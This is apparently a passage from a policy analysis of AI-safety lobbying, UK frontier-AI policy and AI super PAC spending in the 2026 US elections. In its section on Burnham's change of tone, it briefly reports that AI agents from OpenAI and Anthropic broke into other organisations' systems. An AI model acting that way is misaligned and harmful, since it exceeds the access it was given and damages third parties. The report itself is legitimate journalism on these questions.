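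A count like this depends heavily on which measures it includes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Reporters mostly cover the bills that cause a big fight and overlook quieter failures. In December 2024 five senators, including Mitt Romney, introduced a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Commerce Department, and it died when that Congress ended. In Utah a Republican, Doug Fiefia, proposed a transparency law with the same thresholds as SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

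Including failures like these would make safety-focused groups look weaker than they do in the table. But the table could also understate their influence, because a group that persuades a committee to change one definition in an obscure bill may leave no public trace. The table also omits some industry defeats. The same trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

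## UK policy since 2023 compared with what safety groups asked for

Parliament has passed no law on frontier AI, so Britain has no equivalent of SB 53 to compare with what each side wanted. The critics' best British evidence comes from 2023. In about eight months, Rishi Sunak's government went from barely mentioning the risk of an AI catastrophe to hosting an international summit about it, and several of its advisers had links to effective altruism.

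### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The government published a white paper on AI in March 2023. Politico later noted that it dealt with existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, in four words, "high impact, low probability". That spring, interest in ChatGPT peaked, the Future of Life Institute called for its six-month pause, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI".

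On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including all three company heads. Sunak said he was "looking very carefully" at such risks. By June, when he announced the summit, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

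Hogarth became chair of a new government taskforce with £100 million to spend. Ministers had first wanted it to build up Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth it put more emphasis on safety. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced that the summit would deal only with frontier AI.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park at the start of November. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments evaluate their models before release.

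### Advisers with links to effective altruism

In September 2023, Politico looked into the people behind this change and found that three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had money from donors linked to effective altruism. Two of the three were the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. ARC Evals' parent organisation had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from a fund that Jaan Tallinn set up. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor and one of the taskforce's two researchers, had a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant for work on extinction risk and called himself "EA-adjacent". One of his doctoral students had been advising the government on AI policy since April.

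Before the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging to lend its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) one day a week. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, told a conference of effective altruists in London to consider joining the government or taking a secondment there, because most officials did not know the arguments about AI risk. Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said there had definitely been a push to move people from such organisations into policymaking. He had reservations because he thought researchers would lose their independence.

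The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, published its own investigation shortly before the summit and called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". Paul Christiano, a taskforce member, worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Clifford's investment company had taken money from two DeepMind founders. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who advised the taskforce, had founded a research institute that received $10 million from Google over several years.

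The Citizens counted more of Krueger's grants and reached a total of about $2.3 million. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an article based on the same investigation, says he received this money "personally". That is misleading for at least the $1 million grant, which Politico described as support for his research.

Most of the commercial links in these reports are to Google or OpenAI. Among the taskforce's leaders and members, only Hogarth had a direct financial link to Anthropic, having invested in it and several other AI firms. The reports therefore support a general complaint about large AI companies better than they support Sacks's complaint about Anthropic.

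A government spokesperson denied that effective altruism had influenced AI policy and said that Clifford was not part of the core movement. The government also said that it had consulted widely on the white paper. It made DSIT and Hogarth himself responsible for handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest, and the taskforce promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts. DSIT did not reply when a Byline Times writer asked what this meant in practice. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy offered a different defence, saying that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

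The most specific evidence of an attempt to shape a rule concerns licensing. In July 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and GovAI, with academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, published a paper exploring a licensing system for the most powerful models. The Centre presented it at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers and senior DSIT officials, according to a memo that Politico saw. Despite this access, Sunak's government chose voluntary testing and set up no licensing system.

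### Why Sunak changed his mind

Sunak might have changed his mind without any of these advisers. The heads of the three leading developers had told him about their technology in person a week before the extinction statement. Their influence is hard to separate from that of effective altruism, though, because all three companies had connections to the movement. A chief executive who warned Sunak about catastrophe might have been repeating what he had learned from the same researchers years earlier.

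Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI. The official committee that later reviewed his job at Anthropic called him "the driving force" behind the summit. Frontier safety suited that ambition because DeepMind was in London, and Oxford and Cambridge already had researchers on the subject. The government therefore had its own reason to seek out safety researchers, so their presence on a taskforce does not show that they persuaded ministers to focus on frontier safety.

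ChatGPT had also alarmed governments around the world. In the United States, Biden issued his executive order two days before the Bletchley summit. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Politico that his colleagues had petitioned the government for years and he was "not sure we've gotten any better at it". He has some reason to play down the movement's influence, but the dates support him. The groups had been making much the same case before March, when the white paper contained only four words on it.

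ChatGPT largely explains why governments acted in 2023, but it does less to explain why Britain concentrated on catastrophic risks from future models rather than on discrimination, privacy or copyright. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a critic of the new direction, said that arguments about superintelligence had been "on the fringes of credible discussion" six months earlier. Safety-focused groups had papers and trained people ready when the prime minister sought them. These groups probably influenced the summit's subject and the taskforce's staffing, even if they did not cause the government's sudden interest in AI.

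### The law that Labour promised

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on LabourList, cites this promise. Labour won the July 2024 election and included a line on the subject in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation.

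Ministers had quite a narrow bill in mind, which would have made companies submit their models to the institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. The leading developers had already agreed to this testing at Bletchley, so the bill was much closer to their existing practice than to the licences the two think tanks had explored.

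In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. Three months later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism of European regulation by Vance and Elon Musk explained the delay.

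In June 2025 Kyle delayed the narrow bill again in favour of a later "comprehensive" one that would also address the government's copyright dispute with musicians and other artists. Mediafax attributes the delay to a wish to stay aligned with Washington and a fear of discouraging investment. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's column *The upcoming King’s Speech* counted 20 months with "no bill, no consultation and very little comment".

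If the Guardian's sources were right, the Trump administration had more influence over this bill than any British safety group. The groups did keep the institute, which continued testing frontier models, although some observers saw its new name as a retreat from caution. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

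The institute may even have made a law less likely. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thinks the institute's special access to American models is part of the reason the government wants to stay "in lock step" with the United States (Nation.Cymru, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). That access depends on Washington as well as the companies. The Trump administration temporarily cut off testing bodies outside the United States, and the institute had resumed its work by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

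### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, was one of the critics Politico quoted in 2023. He said that close ties to the AI companies had made this branch of effective altruism "very subservient" to them, and called it a "real regulatory capture story". Miotti went on to found and run ControlAI, which has become the most visible safety campaign in Westminster.

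ControlAI began briefing members of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures late in 2024. By 5 May 2026 its statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them MPs or peers, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three staff did most of this work, in more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians who had not backed the campaign before their briefing signed afterwards. The post rates the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, but its two writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

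The signatures are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The statement warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign it without going much beyond the party's manifesto. ControlAI itself wants much more. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer listed its proposals as a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licensing.

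Two attempts to put such ideas into law show that the 125 signatures have had limited influence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government has since rejected this "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

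In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that it would ban any AI system able to seriously damage Britain's security by disabling or getting around the authorities. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help build such a system. The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but the bill had no government support, and such bills usually have little chance of passing, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) pointed out.

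ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, and Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Sobel's bill would outlaw the most advanced systems Anthropic might hope to build, even though a critic could treat Tallinn's backing of both organisations as another tie between a safety campaign and a cautious developer.

Demand for a law has also spread beyond people who worry mainly about extinction. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats AI poses to human rights. Those threats include discrimination and surveillance as well as rogue superintelligence, so Bender and Gebru might prefer this reason to ControlAI's. If ministers eventually introduce a bill, they could be responding to either group of critics, or both.

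### What has changed since September 2026

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has talked about AI risk far more than Starmer did. He told the United Nations in September that governments must heed warnings about an existential threat. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that British officials told developers they expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate if they did not get it. But Burnham did not sign a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany and Canada.

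On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help with loss-of-control risks and incident reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty, still only under consideration, might apply to the victims of an AI incident but not to the companies that built the AI.

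On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety by November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four "guardrails" he wants other countries to accept:

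- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He announced no bill on frontier AI and asked companies to be transparent without requiring it. So the groups have won the prime minister's attention and a place on the G20's agenda, but they still don't have the law that Labour promised in 2024.

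Campaigners probably deserve little credit for the change in tone. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. A cyberattack had also just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. He attributed his alarm to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute was set up in 2023, so the people who shaped it then may have influenced his government later, perhaps more than a campaign could have. The institute itself was cautious in its letter to him, calling the pace of progress "highly uncertain".

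Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. His guardrails on openness and independent experts resemble principles for legislation that Amodei published in November, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises. Amodei also proposed measures to manage the pace of frontier development, but Burnham's list includes no such measures. Safety-focused groups had also been asking for outside checks for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where the prime minister got the idea.

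### Did Britain favour one developer?

Britain has no law on frontier AI, so it has no coverage threshold or licence that could favour Anthropic over a competitor. The voluntary testing agreements cover all the leading Western developers. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, Narayan said in August that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from the major companies.

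The lack of a mandatory testing law may even have hurt cautious developers a little. A company that already submits its models for testing would have lost very little if Parliament had made testing compulsory, while a competitor would have lost the option to withdraw, which it still has under the voluntary system.

Anthropic signed a non-binding agreement with the UK government in February 2025. It covers the use of Claude in public services, good practice for AI in government, research with the AI Security Institute, data on AI's economic effects, and support for British start-ups and universities. It guarantees no purchases, though it could help Anthropic win contracts later.

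OpenAI signed a similar memorandum in July 2025, and Google DeepMind made an agreement with the government that December. Both also cover public services and work with the institute. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had a memorandum too, which Kyle discussed with the company at a meeting listed by DSIT (2025). City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reported a further agreement for Google's cloud business, under which Google is to help public bodies replace old computer systems and train up to 100,000 workers by 2030. Anthropic's agreement came first among the three frontier developers, but its terms don't put OpenAI or Google at a disadvantage.

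The Competition and Markets Authority did make decisions that suited Anthropic. It investigated the company's partnerships with Google and Amazon and concluded that neither counted as a merger it could review. This spared Anthropic a longer inquiry, but it also spared Google and Amazon, and neither Politico nor The Citizens connected safety-focused groups with competition policy.

### Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

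In October 2025 Anthropic and Microsoft each announced that Sunak had become a paid senior adviser. He was still an MP, and as a former minister he had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed such jobs for conflicts of interest.

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found no sign that Sunak's job at Anthropic was a reward. He had met the company only in groups, including at the May 2023 roundtable, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. But the committee noted that some of his AI policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic". It also saw a "reasonable concern" that hiring him might seem to give the company unfair access to government at a time of intense lobbying over AI rules.

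Sunak said that he would advise Anthropic's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends, have no contact with the British government, and give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. ACOBA attached these conditions:

- He may not use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he may not lobby the government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help it.
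- Over the same period, he may not advise on bids or contracts with the government, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
- His work in those two years must stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid conflicts with his time as prime minister.

Sunak left office in July 2024, so all but the first of these conditions ended in July 2026, before the latest arguments about an AI bill. Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying still applies to him as an MP. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) recommends extending the ban on lobbying by former ministers to at least five years.

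ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) to Sunak covered his second job, at Microsoft. Hersey (2025) reported in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* that the committee was worried about access and influence in both the Microsoft and Anthropic roles and put conditions on each. Microsoft was a major investor in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, so if Sunak's name and knowledge are worth something to an AI company, both sides of that competition were paying for them.

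### What British lobbying records leave out

Sunak's case left a much more detailed public record than ordinary lobbying does. The statutory register covers only consultants, so Anthropic, Google and ControlAI can send their own staff to lobby without registering. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Lobbying Seminar Summary Note* adds that the law leaves out consultants' contacts with special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers. The law also exempts consultants who are not registered for VAT, the British sales tax. Transparency International UK estimates from 2020 records that the register covers at most 4% of the lobbyists who meet the government, but calls the data inconclusive.

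Lists of ministers' meetings fill some of the gap, because they include companies' own staff. They show that DSIT officials met Anthropic in December 2024 to discuss its AI agents and public services, two months before the memorandum. But officials met Google at least eight times that quarter, more than any other company, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025). Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 161 meetings between the government and technology companies or their trade groups in Labour's first half-year. Democracy for Sale also obtained documents in which the government asked Google's AI chief to "sense check" its new AI policy.

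The lgonza post found 530 ministerial meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. At DSIT, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one, and Google alone had more meetings (37) than everyone outside the industry combined (28). ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments. These figures come from ControlAI's allies, but they are based on official lists. They suggest that ministers heard far more from companies than from safety campaigners, and more from Google than from the developer that critics now accuse of regulatory capture.

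The official lists of ministers' meetings reveal little about what anyone asked for. In the second half of 2025, the average entry for a meeting's purpose was 11 words, compared with 118 for an entry in Scotland's lobbying register. When Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, met a data-centre company that October, the list from DSIT (2026) gave the purpose as "To discuss AI infrastructure". Some meetings never appear. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* revealed that Varun Chandra, a business adviser to Starmer, had 16 undisclosed meetings in a year with executives from six large technology companies, none of which was Anthropic.

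The same gaps hide the work of safety-focused groups. ControlAI's meetings with backbench MPs aren't recorded as ministerial meetings, and neither is its briefing for the prime minister's office if it was with special advisers. The public knows about them mainly because ControlAI advertises them. A more discreet think tank could brief the same people and leave no official trace. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2023 presentation might have stayed out of public view if Politico had not obtained the memo.

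In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official watchdog, recommended that everyone who lobbies the government should have to register, including companies' own staff. In *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules* (2026), Unlock Democracy supported the idea and wanted ministers to close the remaining loopholes too. In earlier evidence published by UK Parliament, Harry Rich, the registrar of consultant lobbyists, favoured keeping the register for consultants only, provided that ministers' own disclosures were good enough. Disclosure entries of 11 words fall far short of that condition.

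## The 2026 US congressional elections

Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so American elections leave a much better public record than British lobbying does. In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks of super PACs together spent at least $117 million to elect a Congress that suited their views on AI. Anthropic is the largest known donor to one network. The main donors to the other are Andreessen's venture capital firm, its two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

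### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as an AI version of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used against unfriendly candidates in 2024. Its main committee passes money to Think Big for Democratic races and to American Mission for Republican ones. A related non-profit, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements and doesn't have to name its donors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It wants Congress to set a single national framework that would override stronger state laws.

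Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the FEC, as HR NEWS (2026) pointed out. Unpaid pledges may explain much of the difference.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network in response. Of its three super PACs, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. It supports transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on chips, and it opposes preemption of state laws.

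Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Scripps News later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which implies that the company gave about $20 million more. Amodei added $1 million of his own. The Los Angeles Times reported that donors whose names are not public had given millions more, so nobody outside the group can say how much came from Moskovitz, Tallinn or other donors with links to effective altruism.

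OpenAI said in June that it did not direct the Leading the Future network's activities or "have visibility into their operations", and that the Brockmans had given their money personally, according to Gizmodo. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found some reasons to doubt this. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, had advised on setting up the network. The director of Build American AI also told Transformer by text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI.

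Anthropic gave money directly to Public First Action on condition that the group not spend it on elections. This condition probably makes little difference, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and general advertising, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

These donations fit Sacks's accusation better than the grants and fellowships in Washington do, because Anthropic, the company he accuses, is paying for a political campaign. But Public First opposes the kind of preemption in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, so it does not simply repeat the company's positions.

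Most of the advertisements did not mention AI, so voters probably learned little about any of this from them. An American Mission or Jobs and Democracy ad might praise a Republican's loyalty to Trump or a Democrat's fight with drug companies. In *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center had accused two Leading the Future affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, of hiding the final recipients of over 90% of their spending by sending it through new Delaware companies.

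### How much they spent and who won

According to Bloomberg's post-election count, which NDTV Profit republished, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its races were still uncalled, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so it could have as many as 43 winners.

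The totals from FEC records are much lower. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises a count by CNBC, and HR NEWS summarises one by the Intercept, a news site. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives one of the figures needed to split the Intercept's combined total in two.

| Count | Leading the Future | Supporters of stricter rules |
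| --- | --- | --- |
| FEC records to 20 October (CNBC) | about $34m | $39.0m (several groups) |
| FEC records to 26 October (the Intercept) | $34.8m | $24.4m (Public First only) |
| After the election (Bloomberg) | at least $54m | more than $63m (Public First's own figure) |

The FEC figures cover spending for or against particular federal candidates. They leave out general advertising about policy, spending in the last days of the campaign, and spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. Even so, it is hard to account for the whole $39 million gap between Public First's own total and its October filings. The $63 million probably includes a good deal of money that didn't go directly toward electing anyone.

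Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but these rates are very weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. If a group picked 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with a 40% chance, an average of about 41 of its 48 candidates would win even if it spent nothing (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2).

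When Leading the Future did take risks, it usually lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays Wired's finding that most of its candidates in competitive races were defeated. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. The biggest failure was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and a new super PAC with close links to the network, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her between them. (Bloomberg put it at more than $4.1 million.)

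Those defeats don't prove that the money was useless, because all three candidates were Republicans in a bad year for their party. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* counted at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats for the Democrats. The swing to the Democrats also affected Public First, whose Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. It spent almost $1.6 million to help Scott Singer win a Republican primary in Florida, but he then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported with $310,000. Moskowitz's win counts as a success for Leading the Future, although a Democratic incumbent had a good chance of winning that year without help.

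Spending by other groups makes the effect even harder to isolate. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* describes a series of Democratic primaries in which AI, cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups all helped the more centrist candidate.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races. The main exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerrold Nadler was retiring. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target. He was far from being the front-runner then, according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

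Leading the Future tried to use effective altruism against Bores. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was acting for the movement. Its advertisements reminded voters that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, since convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores according to Bloomberg, $8.2 million according to HR NEWS and $8.3 million according to CNBC. Reports differ more on the spending in support of him. HR NEWS puts Public First's spending at $13.2 million, while Bloomberg and CNBC both put it at about $15 million. Dream NYC, a separate super PAC, had spent more than $1.7 million on Bores by mid-June, most of it from one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee who both work on safety. Adding this to the HR NEWS figure gives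 $14.9 million, so the higher figures may include both groups' spending, although neither Bloomberg nor CNBC mentions Dream NYC.

On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, although Public First had outspent Leading the Future by at least 60%. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

But Lasher had much more behind him than Leading the Future's attacks on his opponent, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of AI money on either side. Governor Hochul, Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his campaign. Including that $10 million, the outside money that helped Lasher came to about $18 million, slightly more than the money for Bores.

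Leading the Future's attacks could still have decided the primary if they persuaded about two in every hundred voters to switch from Bores to Lasher. But they also gave Bores, who was little known, a famous enemy, and the Intercept reported that many observers thought the spending had helped him. Without the attacks, Public First might also have had less reason to spend so heavily on one primary. The result doesn't show how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

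Leading the Future gained little on policy in any case. It spent $8 million to stop the RAISE Act's author, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). The network did not campaign against Lasher.

### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Two other candidates who had worked on state AI laws did win seats in Congress. Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law, won the state's 8th district. Public First supported both, and gave $3 million to a committee for Wiener, less than a quarter of what it spent on Bores.

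Neither Wiener nor Rutinel faced a campaign like the one against Bores. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, found that Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats by July, roughly what it had spent on Bores alone. Wiener was already a prominent state senator, and San Francisco was bound to elect a Democrat. Rutinel ran in a harder district, which had elected a Republican in 2024. He made his AI record central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. The Democratic wave also helped him.

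Their victories show that a candidate can write an AI law and still win a seat in Congress, but they are weak evidence that Public First's money caused the wins. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, is probably a better example of a candidate the money helped. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million on her Democratic primary in March, which she won so narrowly that even a small effect could have changed the result.

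### What campaign money usually achieves

The best-known research on persuasion suggests that spending in general elections has little effect. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer by then, and a leaflet or a visit rarely changes that. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

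Most of those experiments tested personal contact, phone calls and mail, while super PACs spend heavily on television. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television advertising and found that it does move votes, with a larger effect in races for lower offices than for president. The two networks' money may therefore have more effect than the experiments' average of zero suggests. But the gain comes from showing more advertisements than the other side, so in an expensive race the two sides' advertising may largely cancel out.

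Both networks seem to have understood that their money would have the most effect in primaries, which received about 74% of the spending that CNBC counted. In a safe seat, the primary effectively chooses the next member of Congress, who may then stay for decades. Relatively few people vote in these primaries, and many of them know little about the candidates.

Even in primaries, there are limits to what money can do. In 2022 Bankman-Fried paid for most of Protect Our Future, a super PAC focused on pandemic prevention that spent $24 million in Democratic primaries. More than $10 million of that went to support Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to effective altruism who ran in Oregon and finished a distant second. A huge win can also make spending look more effective than it was. Al Olszewski complained that he "got crushed" in a Montana Republican primary after a Leading the Future committee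 spent $877,000 on his opponent's behalf, but he lost by 30 points, far more than that sum would normally achieve.

### Frightening politicians

A super PAC can also influence politicians it never advertises against. If other legislators saw what happened to Bores and decided to avoid AI bills, Leading the Future might have got good value for its $8 million. This effect would be very hard to detect, since a legislator who drops a bill has no reason to announce it.

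The limited evidence suggests that the threat lost force during 2026. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive group, argued that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money. He wants stricter rules himself, but the behaviour of some of Leading the Future's own candidates supports his argument. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after the network had spent $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". These statements suggest that the network's spending gave it little control over the positions of candidates it backed.

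OpenAI also faced a backlash from its own employees, who pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to explain the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Their complaints grew after Bores lost. In internal messages obtained by Semafor, staff warned that the connection was damaging OpenAI's reputation and might drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026).

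Some OpenAI employees gave money to the other side. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) cites an analysis that found people listing OpenAI as their employer donated about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. At least three OpenAI researchers also gave $5,000 each to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June to oppose Leading the Future.

In September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. In a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Brockman told staff that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. In October a spokesperson for the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said Conway would not give again either.

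These withdrawals hurt Leading the Future more than Public First's advertisements seemed able to. Most of the people responsible were OpenAI employees, and Anthropic may have benefited from their unease without arranging it. If OpenAI's staff were right about the danger of losing colleagues to Anthropic, Leading the Future had given a cautious developer a hiring advantage that legislation would not have provided.

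### Winning seats and passing laws

Public First's ten winners make up less than 2% of Congress. Their expertise could give them more influence than that, especially on a subject few of their colleagues know well. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 54 seats, would need six Republicans. They would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

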